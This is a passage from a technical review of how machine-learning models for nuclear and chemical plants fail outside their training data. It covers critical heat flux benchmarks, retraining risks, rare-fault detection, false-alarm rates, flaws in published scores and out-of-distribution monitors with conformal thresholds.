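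The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency organised a harder test. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions. The teams trained their models on 24,579 measurements from uniformly heated tubes, produced by 59 sources over 60 years, and then predicted 560 unseen measurements. About 250 of these were outside the training range: 219 came from tubes wider than 16 mm, and 34 had a water flow above 8,000 kilograms per square metre per second.

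The organisers compared the models with a 2006 lookup table that engineers had built from the same tube data. On unseen cases inside the training range, the best models' errors were between a half and a third of the table's. On the wide tubes, they were about half. These ratios describe only the best models and depend on how well the table itself performs, so they don't directly measure how much the models worsened. The models scored significantly worse outside the training range than they had inside it. The organisers could not compare them with the table at the high flows.

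Neural networks deteriorated more on the wide tubes than models built from decision trees did. This is probably because a decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives one value for each, so outside the range of its training data it repeats the value of the nearest box. A neural network usually continues a trend, which can take it much further from the truth. Repeating the nearest value is safer only if the real quantity changes slowly.

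Le Corre and colleagues also varied one input at a time and plotted all the models' predictions together. The predictions were mostly consistent where measurements existed and spread widely where there were none, even in gaps within the overall range of the data. Nearly all the models used the heated length of the tube as an input. The organisers point out that this length is correlated with critical heat flux in the database but does not cause it. According to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, the full report is due at the end of 2026, and teams have until September 2027 to submit their first results on transfer to other shapes.

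### How much does physics help?

A reactor core contains bundles of rods with water flowing between them, rather than single heated tubes. In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) tested six models trained on tubes against 4,863 measurements from square bundles. Every input was within its training range in 67% of the bundle cases, but only 49% of the cases lay inside the convex hull of the training data, or 36% if heated length counted as an input. The median distance from a bundle case to the nearest tube measurement was almost 30 times the median distance between neighbouring tube measurements.

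The largest difference was in the diameter. For a tube, this is the width of the pipe, but for a bundle the simulation program calculates an equivalent diameter for the space between the rods. The same input therefore has a different physical meaning for bundles, and a third of the bundle values were larger than any in the tube data.

Two of the six models learned critical heat flux directly. The other four were hybrids, in which a neural network predicted the error in an estimate from an established method, either the 2006 lookup table or the Bowring correlation, a formula from 1972. Half of the models also used heated length.

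| Method | Uses heated length | Median error on tubes | Median error on bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table alone | no | 11.86% | 23.47% |
| Bowring correlation alone | – | 32.51% | 36.89% |
| Neural network alone | no | 7.61% | 20.24% |
| Neural network alone | yes | 5.43% | 18.33% |
| Lookup table with learned correction | no | 6.92% | 15.46% |
| Lookup table with learned correction | yes | 5.05% | 21.76% |
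| Bowring with learned correction | no | 7.71% | 28.67% |
| Bowring with learned correction | yes | 5.54% | 20.55% |

Five of the six learned models still had a lower median error than the lookup table on bundles, which is a success for models trained without bundle data. But their errors were two to four times as large as on tubes, and the ranking changed, with the best model on tubes coming fifth of these eight methods on bundles. Leaving out heated length helped the lookup-table hybrid but made the other two kinds of model worse, so an engineer could not have used the tube results to choose between versions. The bundle ranking is also uncertain, because Furlong and colleagues trained each model 20 times to measure its error on tubes but tested only one trained copy of each on bundles. Part of the difference may therefore be due to chance.

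The direction of the error also matters, because the danger comes from overestimating critical heat flux. All the methods in this study tended to underestimate it. In a smaller study, *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026) found that a lookup-table hybrid overestimated it in six of eight bundle tests, once by 13.5%, while the neural network alone underestimated it in all eight. The hybrid was still more accurate, with an average absolute error of 6.4% against 14.8% for the neural network. Its mean error was only 1.30%, but overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that figure.

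A hybrid's accuracy in new conditions depends on how well its physics holds there. The Bowring hybrid without heated length was less accurate on bundles than the plain lookup table, because the correction it had learned on tubes did not remove the formula's errors on bundles. *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019) had already reported that the choice of physics model affected extrapolation more when training data were few. General laws are safer to build in than fitted formulas, because energy is conserved in any pump, but a performance curve measured on the old pump may be wrong for its replacement.

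Even a good hybrid model depends on the program that supplies its inputs. In one simulated bundle, a different assumption about how water mixes between neighbouring channels changed the calculated safety margin by more than 45%.

### Adapting a model without knowing the answers

Domain adaptation adjusts a model using data from the new conditions, usually without access to the true outcomes. One common approach transforms the new data to match the overall distribution of the old data, then applies the original model. If a replacement sensor reads two degrees high, this amounts to subtracting two degrees, and the model works again.

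Adapting a model by matching new data to its training data can hide faults, because the method cannot distinguish a harmless difference from a fault. If a station installs a new pump with a defective bearing and adapts its monitor to the first month of readings, the adaptation would treat the bearing's extra heat as a feature of the new pump and remove this evidence of the defect. The method can also cause errors when faults are more or less common in the new data than in the old. If a tenth of the old samples were faulty and all the new ones are healthy, matching the two distributions would push some healthy samples towards the faulty group.

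Some inspections of the new equipment would reduce both dangers because they would provide true outcomes. Ifeanyi and Coble propose domain adaptation as future work for Hope Creek, so its value there is still unknown.

### Retraining and the faults it can add

Retraining on new data with known outcomes is the most direct remedy. Unlike reweighting, it can add examples of conditions that the original training data didn't cover. However, the retrained model may make errors in cases the old model got right.

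Regular retraining can hide a slow fault. Suppose a bearing's temperature rises by half a degree a month and the monitor raises an alarm at three degrees above the model's prediction. With a frozen model, the alarm would sound after about six months. But a model retrained every month on the latest readings would raise its prediction along with the temperature, so the gap would stay near half a degree and the alarm would never sound.

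In *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, Lim, Lee and Bang (2026) tested a system designed to limit such damage. They used an experimental loop that reproduces the main components of a pressurised-water reactor. Their surrogate model used the last 60 seconds of readings to forecast 77 temperatures, pressures and flows for the next 10 seconds. They trained it on normal operation, power reductions and simulated losses of electrical power, then ran it on two unfamiliar sequences. In one, they had added a heat pipe that removed heat by a new route.

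The frozen model's average error was 2.91 on its training records and 7.06 on the new sequences. These averages combine quantities in different units, so they are useful only for comparison. In the adaptive versions, the current model kept forecasting while the system trained possible replacements in the background. A replacement took over only if it lowered the mean error without worsening the largest errors or several other measures. The system mixed old records into the training data to keep the model from forgetting them, and it could return to the last stable model if the forecasts became physically implausible.

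| Version | Average error on the new sequences | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 7.06 | – |
| Scheduled background retraining | 6.96 | 1.5% |
| Retraining under fixed rules | 6.54 | 7.3% |
| Background retraining with five AI agents advising at every step | 5.72 | 19.0% |

In the version with the lowest error, language-model agents suggested when to retrain and which type of model to try, but fixed rules still decided whether a replacement could take over. The advantage over the frozen model was statistically clear in these tests, but the study does not show that the agents were worth adding, because the differences between the adaptive versions were not statistically clear. The study also used only two sequences, each run three times with different random starting points.

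On average, the models did not forget their earlier training. Error on the original records fell from 2.91 to 1.96 after adaptation, although the system had kept training on those records, and some individual forecasts got worse. The frozen model still performed better during parts of the new sequences. Lim and colleagues warn that frequent updating can amplify sensor faults, overfit the model to the latest readings, and promote a replacement that is accurate at the moment but fragile under other conditions. Their design could return to the previous model after persistent large errors, but they switched this feature off in the reported tests, so its value remains unmeasured.

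This kind of adaptation benefits from having the correct answer ten seconds after each forecast, which many plant applications don't have. For a model that diagnoses bearing wear, the answer may not be available until someone opens the pump months later, and feedback on the faults it missed may never arrive. The check on replacement models was also short, using two evaluation windows of recent data and samples of past data. A replacement could pass it after losing the ability to recognise an accident that appears in neither the recent data nor the past samples.

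## Why are rare faults hard to learn and hard to test for?

Engineers can retrain a model only on recorded faults, and a plant may have run for decades without recording the ones they fear most. A station with 10,000 hourly vibration records from its pumps might have 10 that show a failing bearing. Those 10 records have little influence on training and are too few to show whether the model learned to recognize the fault.

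### How averaging discounts rare faults

If a share π of the training records are faulty, the average loss that training minimises is

(1 − π) × (average loss on healthy records) + π × (average loss on faulty records).

In the pump example, 0.1% of records are faulty (π = 0.001), so an improvement on those records counts 1/999 as much as the same improvement on the healthy ones. A model that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate.

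The discount matters most where healthy and faulty pumps can look alike. To make as few errors as possible, a model should report a fault only when the reading makes a fault more likely than not. By Bayes' rule, this requires

p(x | fault) / p(x | healthy) > (1 − π) / π = 999,

where the left-hand side is how much more typical reading x is of a faulty pump than of a healthy one. The model would therefore call a pump healthy even if its reading were 500 times more typical of a faulty one. That would be the right decision only if a missed fault cost less than about twice as much as a false alarm.

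Developers can lower the ratio needed for an alarm by reweighting. Multiplying the loss on each faulty record by w reduces the ratio to (1 − π) / (wπ), which is 1 when w = 999. Ideally, the weight reflects how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. But reweighting adds no information. All 10 faulty records may come from one bearing that failed in one way, and a model trained with a large weight on them may learn the peculiarities of that bearing. Reweighting also distorts the model's probabilities. If a model trained with a weight of 999 gives a 50% chance of a fault, the real chance is 0.1%, assuming that faults are as common in the plant as in the records.

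Oversampling copies the faulty records until there are as many of them as healthy ones, which has almost the same effect as reweighting. Some versions average pairs of real records to create new ones. This adds variety, but averaging a record with a valve open and one with it shut produces a record of a half-open valve, which may be impossible in that plant.

Synthetic data can cover faults that the plant has never had, but a model trained on this data learns the simulator's version of each fault, which may differ from the real one. Artificial flaws in weld images may also differ from real flaws.

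Engineers can also train a detector on healthy data alone. The Hope Creek study did this with an autoencoder, which judged each reading by the error in reconstructing it. Most advanced methods use the same approach, according to *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026). Such a detector can react to a fault that nobody foresaw. However, it doesn't identify the fault, it also reacts to harmless changes, and it misses faults that stay within the normal range of variation. Engineers still need records of faults to find out how many it misses.

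A large data set may contain very few separate faults. Dahm, Vasili and colleagues collected 13.4 million normal and 418,080 abnormal operational data points at Purdue University's research reactor for *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025). The abnormal share, 3%, is high for a reactor, but the team staged only eight events. Their preferred model had a perfect score in most tests. Readings taken seconds apart in one event are very similar, so these scores are weak evidence of how the model would handle a new event.

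### How researchers make accident data

Dahm and colleagues note that most nuclear models learn from the output of physics codes, not from measurements. Qi, Xiao and colleagues describe a public benchmark, Nuclear Power Plant Accident Data, in *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants* (2022). They wrote a script that ran PCTRAN, a desktop reactor simulator, 1,217 times for a pressurised-water reactor with three cooling loops. Each accident begins 20 seconds into operation at full power. The simulator then records the plant's state every 10 seconds, for an average of about 4,000 seconds.

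The benchmark has 18 categories, including broken coolant and steam pipes, ruptured steam-generator tubes, unplanned control-rod movements, and normal operation. In 12 of them, the script varies the severity, such as the size of a break. The other six, including normal operation, have one run each, according to *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test whether a model can reject unfamiliar accidents. The benchmark has 1,216 accident runs and one healthy run, whereas a real plant produces far more healthy data than accident data. Researchers can use the benchmark to test whether a model tells a coolant leak from a steam leak, but they cannot estimate a useful false-alarm rate from a single healthy run.

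Qi and colleagues left out accidents in which the systems that should respond also fail, because there are too many combinations to run. A plant with 17 possible accidents and 20 safety components, each of which may work or fail, has 17 × 2²⁰ combinations, or about 18 million. The 1,217 runs took more than 1,350 hours on a desktop computer, so at that speed the full set would take over 2,000 years. But core damage usually requires both an accident and failed safety components, as in the earlier example of a pipe break followed by failure of the injection pumps. Researchers could choose a smaller set of combinations from a plant's event trees.

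The simulations also leave out operators' actions. The script sets the accident, its severity and the length of the run, and the published procedure has no step at which a crew intervenes. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut back the emergency pumps, and a simulation without that action would have shown a different accident.

The instruments at Three Mile Island also misled the crew, whereas a simulator normally reports the values it has calculated. Researchers can add sensor errors afterwards, but they have to decide which ones.

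Simulators also simplify the physics. *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* uses a compact simulator from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute and describes it as a one-dimensional model that cannot simulate all accident phenomena. Qi and colleagues compared results from the PCTRAN simulator with measurements from Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi and reported a match, but few measurements were available because the accident had damaged the instruments.

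Some of these gaps come from the benchmark's design, not the simulator. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* explains that PCTRAN lets users change the starting conditions and make individual components malfunction. A larger benchmark could therefore include accidents that start at half power or with one pump already out of service.

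### From the simulator to a real plant

Reactor accidents are too rare for a direct comparison of simulated and real data, so the best evidence comes from chemical engineering. Researchers in that field have long used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 20 standard faults that was published in 1993. Companies usually keep real process data secret. *NoBOOM* responded to that shortage with a collection of real data, including data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

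In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detectors, 26 of them based on deep learning, on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and on a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. The plant ran with a different liquid in each of three scenarios. Some faults, such as clogging and operator errors, happened during routine operation, and the researchers induced others.

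They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of faulty time that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The last column of the table gives the F1 score of an alarm that is always on, calculated from its recall, which is 1, and its precision, which equals the share of faulty readings.

| Test data | Faulty share of test readings | Average F1 | Best F1 | F1 of a constant alarm |
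|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated process | – | 0.859 | 0.911 | – |
| Water | 25% | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.40 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.58 |
| Oxymethylene ethers | 36% | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.53 |

Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the drop. The simulator's faults are sudden steps, while real ones develop gradually. Real sensors are 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones. The plant's automatic controls also compensate for faults, so a fault may first appear as an unusual valve position while the temperature stays normal.

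These explanations are plausible, but part of the drop probably comes from the scoring. On the simulator, whole test runs count as faulty, which rewards a detector for constant alarms. Hartung and colleagues cite a neural network that scored above 0.93 on the simulated process without any training. On the butanol data, by contrast, a constant alarm would beat the average detector. That comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 based on the overlap between alarm periods and fault periods, while the last column uses ordinary F1.

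Performance on the simulator was also a poor guide to choosing a detector. In the supporting tables from Hartung and colleagues, one forecasting network ranked 28th of 30 on the simulator, first on water and on butanol, and 28th on the ethers. The best deep-learning method averaged 0.590 over the three real data sets, compared with 0.562 for the best classical method. By area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all alarm thresholds, the classical methods had the highest average of any group.

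Neither measure shows how many false alarms a control room would receive. To account for this, engineers can fix a false-alarm rate in advance, called an alarm budget, and compare detectors at that rate. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors at a budget of 0.1% of normal readings. It adds the same seven types of disturbance, representing cyberattacks, to the Tennessee Eastman simulator and to recordings from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. The table counts the disturbances in which the best detector of each kind flagged at least half of the disturbed readings.

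| Kind of detector | Simulator (of 7) | Sodium loop (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical statistics | 6 | 5 |
| Neural networks | 3 | 0 |
| Models of dependencies between signals | 5 | 1 |
| Causal models | 6 | 2 |

On the sodium loop, the better neural network flagged at most 12% of the readings in each of these disturbances. One of the seven went undetected by every kind of detector on both processes. These percentages are shares of readings, so a detector that flags only a tenth of the readings during a long disturbance may still alert the crew.

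The ranking of the detectors partly carried over from one process to the other. At the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs ranked in opposite orders on the two processes, compared with the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Blakely claims that the association is positive, but not that it is statistically significant. An engineer could use simulator results to draw up a shortlist of detectors, but not to predict how many disturbances a detector would catch in the plant.

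His study can't show that simulation itself caused the difference, because a chemical plant and a sodium loop differ in many other ways. He also tested the detectors on a period that was part of their training data, which may have affected some types of detector more than others. The sodium loop's record contained no segments that he classed as startup, shutdown or trouble, so the study tested artificial disturbances to a steady plant rather than real faults.

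Blakely's classical detectors did better than his neural networks, while Hartung and colleagues found a small advantage for deep learning on F1. The two studies used different faults, detectors and scores, so they do not show which kind of detector is better for a nuclear plant. Blakely and Hartung's group agree that high scores on a simulator are a poor basis for expecting high scores elsewhere.

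### A year of false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a monitor makes a great many decisions. One that takes a reading every minute takes 525,600 a year and, at that rate, gives about 526 false alarms. If a real fault occurs once in ten years and the detector always catches it, the real share of its alarms is

0.1 / (525.6 + 0.1) ≈ 1 in 5,257.

The calculation already assumes perfect detection, so better detection cannot improve this figure. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 5 million readings for half of the alarms to be real.

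Staff might tolerate ten false alarms a week from one monitor, but at that rate a plant with 200 monitors would have about 12 an hour, and people would soon stop investigating them. The number of false alarms also depends on how often a monitor outputs a decision. Each of Blakely's detectors could output one every 30 seconds, so his 0.1% limit allows about three false alarms a day, and a 1% limit would allow about 29. He leaves the acceptable number to each site.

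False alarms tend to come in clusters, because a hot afternoon or a loose sensor affects many readings in a row. If each false reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a cluster lasts ten minutes on average. If the software groups each cluster into one alarm, the 526 false readings become about 53 alarms a year.

A persistence rule sounds the alarm only after several abnormal readings in a row. If readings were independent, requiring three in a row would cut false alarms to 525,600 × 0.001³ a year, or about one every 1,900 years. If false readings cluster, so that each has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a false alarm will reach a third reading with probability 0.9², or 81%, and the same rule removes only about a fifth of the grouped alarms.

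| Rule | False alarms a year | Real share of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Every abnormal reading is an alarm | 526 | 1 in 5,257 |
| Each cluster is one alarm | 53 | 1 in 527 |
| Three abnormal readings in a row | 43 | 1 in 427 |
| Thirty abnormal readings in a row | 2.5 | 1 in 26 |

The last rule is practical for one monitor, but it delays every alarm by half an hour. That delay is harmless for a bearing that wears out over months but far too long for a broken coolant pipe. Hartung and colleagues point to the same trade-off in distillation, where faults develop over 10 to 60 minutes.

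The table also assumes that the detector flags every reading during a real fault. If it instead has an independent 90% chance of flagging each reading, it takes nearly four hours on average to flag 30 in a row. Requiring flags on only 24 of the last 30 readings would make the rule less sensitive to occasional misses. Grouping can also hide a real fault that begins during a false alarm, because the fault may join the same group and get no alarm of its own.

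### Errors that inflate published scores

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during training. Developers often cut a long recording into short segments and divide these at random between the training and test sets, so the test set contains near-copies of the training data. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) reports accuracy of almost 100% on a public set of bearing-fault data when segments or repeated measurements from the same physical bearing appeared in both sets, a result the study calls overoptimistic. A model can score that well by recognising the bearing instead of the fault. Keeping all the data from each bearing in only one of the two sets prevents this shortcut, although a model may still learn accidental features of the data collection.

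Simulated accident data also needs to be split carefully into training and test sets. *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction* keeps each run of the accident benchmark entirely in one set, which prevents leakage between overlapping segments. But the benchmark varies severity in small steps, so the training set may include breaks of 49 and 51 cm² when the test set includes one of 50 cm². Holding back a whole range of break sizes from training would make the test harder. Oversampling can also cause leakage if developers copy the faulty records before they split the data.

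Generous scoring of time intervals can make a useless detector look excellent. Under one common rule, if a detector flags any reading in a fault, it gets credit for every reading in that fault. Suppose that a test has 30,000 readings, including 10 faults of 300 readings each, and a detector that flags 1% of readings at random. Scored reading by reading, it catches 30 of the 3,000 faulty readings, raises 270 false alarms and gets an F1 score of about 0.02. Under the generous rule, its chance of getting full credit for a fault is

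1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

and its F1 score rises to about 0.93. There is a fair argument for some generosity, because an operator needs only one timely alarm and not 300. Counting detected faults, the delay before each detection and false alarms per day would respect that argument without rewarding random alarms.

Another error is to choose the alarm threshold on the test data. A detector with random scores, tested on 10 healthy and 10 faulty samples, has an expected accuracy of 50% if its threshold is fixed beforehand. If the developers instead try every threshold on those 20 samples and report the best result, the expected accuracy is 62%, and the chance of reaching 70% or more is about one in five. Ifeanyi and Coble's threshold adjustment at Hope Creek is open to this objection, though their detector separated the samples much better than chance would.

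Setting the threshold on training data can cause the opposite problem. A model usually reconstructs familiar readings better than new ones, so it may give more false alarms in use than its budget allows. Blakely set his thresholds on training data and lists this as a limitation of the study. A separate set of healthy records avoids both problems, but it has to be large. At a 0.1% budget, only about one in 1,000 healthy readings falls above the threshold, so with a set of that size a single odd reading can determine the threshold.

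## Can a model tell when it is outside its training data?

A closed-set classifier that diagnoses alarms can name only the causes in its training data. If developers train it on twelve kinds of accident and a thirteenth occurs, the classifier will wrongly assign one of the twelve labels, and a crew that believes the label may follow the wrong procedure. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the training data so that the crew can disregard the model's answer.

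The classifier's own confidence is a poor warning. Most classifiers compute a raw score z for each label and convert the scores to percentages with the softmax function,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

The twelve percentages always add up to 100%, with no share for "none of these". If an unfamiliar accident produces a raw score of 3 for a steam leak and 0 for every other label, the classifier reports a steam leak with 65% confidence. In many networks, the raw scores grow as the readings become more extreme. If the scores double, the confidence rises to 97%, even though the readings are less like the training data. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) therefore calls for a separate check that runs alongside the model, raises few false alarms and needs little computing time.

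### How detectors measure unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for each input and rejects the model's answer if the score is above a threshold. The score that takes the least computation is the classifier's lack of confidence. It can detect an input that resembles two known accidents about equally, because the classifier splits its probability between them, but it fails for extreme readings like those above.

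Distance scores measure how far an input lies from the training data. A common one, the Mahalanobis distance, is

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average of the training data and Σ records how much each reading varies and which readings vary together. A small change in a steady pressure can therefore count for more than a large change in an erratic flow. But the formula treats the data as a single cloud. If a plant has run only at 50% and 100% power, a reading at 75% lies in an empty gap and still gets a low score, because it is close to the average.

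Density scores avoid this mistake by using the nearest training examples instead of the average. One version measures the distance to the fifth-nearest example. It can reject known but rare conditions, which have few neighbours. It also becomes less effective as the number of sensors grows, because small random differences in many readings can hide a large difference in a single reading.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can also indicate that an input is unfamiliar, but the network may reconstruct some such inputs with little error, especially smooth signals that change slowly. At Hope Creek, the autoencoder had trouble detecting faulty samples from a later year.

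Ensemble disagreement is the spread between the answers of several separately trained models. In the critical heat flux benchmark, predictions spread widely where there were no measurements. However, models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, and decision trees are prone to this outside the range of the data. Dropout is a substitute for an ensemble that requires less computation. It repeatedly switches off random parts of one network and compares the answers.

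Ahmad Aseeri's *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* compares eight scores on simulated reactor accidents, five of which are shown in the table. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | Average AUROC | Spread over five training runs |
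|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.784 | 0.079 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.803 | 0.004 |
| Disagreement under dropout | 0.811 | 0.064 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.820 | 0.064 |
| Density (nearest neighbours) | 0.884 | 0.051 |

Density had the highest average, but its lead over the Mahalanobis distance was about as large as the variation between training runs. Even the best score ranked a familiar accident as stranger than an unfamiliar one about 12% of the time.

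### A distance monitor from Idaho

Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, described an early nuclear monitor of this kind, developed with Idaho National Laboratory. They called it LADDR, for Laplacian distributed decay for reliability. It compares each new case x′ with the nearest training example x:

L = exp(−2D), where D = √((x′ − x)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x′ − x)).

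L is 1 if the new case matches a training example exactly, and it approaches 0 as the case moves away. The diagonal matrix V sets how quickly L falls along each variable. Engineers set V by choosing the distance from a training example at which L falls to 0.2. If that distance is 0.18 for some variable, L falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.08. Chen and colleagues rejected predictions with L below 0.5, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. L, which they call a relative reliability, is not the probability that a prediction is right.

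The monitor was tested on simulations of one of two coolant pumps slowing down in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II, a sodium-cooled research reactor in Idaho. A neural network estimated the highest temperature at the centre of the fuel from the coolant flow and the temperature above the core. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated value. The pump slowed to no less than 51.6% of its normal speed in the familiar slowdowns, and to between 38.7% and a complete stop in the unfamiliar ones.

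| | Familiar transients | Unfamiliar transients |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions tested | 19,475 | 14,535 |
| Wrong before filtering | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Rejected by the monitor | 25.8% | 50.0% |
| Wrong among accepted predictions | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Correct predictions rejected | 6.3% | 35.5% |

On the unfamiliar transients, the monitor cut the share of wrong answers from 26.7% of all predictions to 5.5% of those it accepted, but it rejected half of all predictions, including 35.5% of the correct ones. Engineers can tune the monitor to accept fewer wrong answers, but it then rejects more correct ones. When Chen and colleagues tuned it on the training transients to accept no wrong answers, it rejected 10.5% of the correct ones, and when they tuned it to reject no correct answers, 11.6% of those it accepted were wrong.

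These figures do not predict how the monitor would work with a good model, because Chen and colleagues deliberately made the neural network poor to give the monitor errors to catch. The network's error rate was nearly the same on both sets of transients, so most of its errors did not come from unfamiliar conditions. A harder test would use a model that is accurate on familiar transients and fails only on new ones.

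The monitor also used only the two inputs and the fuel temperature. Plants cannot normally measure the fuel temperature, so the monitor would have to rely on the model's own prediction. It can then catch a poor model's gross errors by rejecting predictions that differ from the temperatures recorded under similar conditions. Extending the method to more variables requires far more data. If each training example covers a fifth of the range of every variable, 125 examples could cover three variables, but ten variables would need almost 10 million.

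*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method, DARE, applied to the same reactor. DARE offers several decay curves in place of the single exponential, and the case study has three test sets and a drifting temperature sensor. Drift is hard for any distance monitor to handle because the monitor can react once the readings leave the familiar region, but not while they drift from one familiar condition towards another. *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions* (Manavi, Chen and Paglioni, 2024) proposes using each variable's variance in the distance calculation and extending the method to models that output categories.

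### A threshold with a known error rate

Conformal prediction replaces an arbitrary cut-off with one that limits how often the detector rejects familiar cases. In the split version, developers set aside n familiar runs that they did not use for training and compute a score for each. They then choose an acceptable false-rejection rate α, sort the n scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at position

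k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The detector rejects a new run if its score is above the threshold.

The method relies on exchangeability, which means that the calibration runs and the new run could have come in any order with equal probability. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The detector rejects the run only if its score ranks above place k, so, leaving ties aside,

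P(false rejection) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 142 calibration runs and α = 0.05, for example, k is 136 and the probability is 7/143, or 4.9%. The proof does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the model.

A strict limit needs many calibration runs. The threshold can be one of the n scores only if k ≤ n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. For α = 0.001, that means at least 999 runs. With 998, k would be 999, but there is no 999th score, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and the detector accepts everything.

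With 999 runs, the bound of 0.001 on the false-rejection rate holds on average over the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, but the particular detector that a plant installs can have a higher rate. The threshold is the highest calibration score, and the chance that the true false-rejection rate exceeds 0.3% is 0.997⁹⁹⁹, or about 5%.

The bound also averages over all the known kinds of accident. If steam-line breaks made up a tenth of the runs, a detector could reject half of them and none of the others while still meeting a 5% limit. Calibrating each kind of accident separately would prevent this, but four kinds would need 3,996 runs for a 0.1% limit.

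The most serious gap is that the bound limits only how often the detector rejects a known accident, not how often it accepts an unknown one. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy the bound at α = 0.05 and miss 95% of unknown accidents, and a detector with an infinite threshold would also satisfy it while missing all of them.

### A test with whole accident families withheld

Aseeri combined the density score with conformal prediction in a system called SCOPE and tested it on the accident benchmark built with the PCTRAN simulator. The known accidents were coolant leaks, steam-generator tube ruptures, steam-line breaks and feedwater-line breaks. The other accident families appeared only in the final test. Five of those had 82 to 101 runs each, enough for useful statistics.

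SCOPE converts each 30-reading window of sensor data into a point and measures how far that point lies from its fifth-nearest neighbour in the training data. Consecutive windows overlap, so they are not exchangeable. Aseeri therefore gave each whole run one score, its highest window score, and calibrated on 142 runs. He also tightened the limit by an average factor of 1.52 in case the runs were not fully exchangeable, a precaution not backed by a proof.

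| Target for false rejections | Known accidents rejected | Unknown accidents missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2% | 17.2% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 19.1% |
| 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 1%, without the extra margin | 1.0% | 36.7% |

In the third row the threshold is infinite, so SCOPE met its strictest target perfectly but detected no unknown accidents. According to the study, a finite threshold would have required about 222 calibration runs, but the average margin in its results implies about 151, only nine more than it had.

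The 19.1% of unknown accidents missed at the 5% target came almost entirely from one family.

| Unknown accident | Runs | Detected at the 5% target | Median time to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control rods withdrawn | 100 | 100% | 290 s |
| Sudden loss of electrical load | 99 | 100% | 302 s |
| Control rods inserted | 82 | 100% | 290 s |
| Break in the letdown line, which drains coolant for cleaning | 101 | 100% | 290 s |
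| Coolant boron diluted | 100 | 8.8% | – |

In a boron dilution, water with too little boron enters the coolant and the chain reaction slowly speeds up. If all the unknown accidents at a plant were dilutions, SCOPE would miss more than 90% of them. The overall detection rate therefore depends on the mix of accidents in the test.

Aseeri attributes the missed dilutions to their physical similarity to normal variation, but his results suggest that training also matters. Over five training runs, the detection rate averaged 8.8% with a standard deviation of 19.7 percentage points. That is possible only if one trained copy detected about 44% of the dilutions and the other four almost none. The readings of many dilutions must therefore contain a detectable difference that most copies of the model did not use.

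The times in the table also need careful interpretation. SCOPE cannot reject anything before 290 seconds, however obvious the accident, because its first window of 30 readings, taken 10 seconds apart, ends then. The study's discussion gives a detection time of 7 to 12 minutes, which does not match these results.

Another test withheld each of the four known accident types in turn. SCOPE flagged almost all the coolant leaks, tube ruptures and feedwater-line breaks as unfamiliar, but only 36% of the steam-line breaks, which resemble the other three types. A detector can therefore miss an accident that safety analysts would expect it to recognise as different.

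Aseeri compared several scores on a set of unknown accidents, chose the density score, and used the same accidents for the final results. An earlier combination of scores had missed about 87% of the letdown-line breaks. Density may well be the better score, but only a new set of accidents could give an unbiased detection rate.

Rejection does not necessarily correct confusion between known accidents. Before any rejection, SCOPE identified the right known accident in an average of 95.2% of runs across five trained copies. Four copies scored at least 98%, which implies about 83% for the fifth. Aseeri intends SCOPE for use after an alarm or reactor trip, so its error bound does not cover normal operation.

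### When future runs differ from the calibration runs

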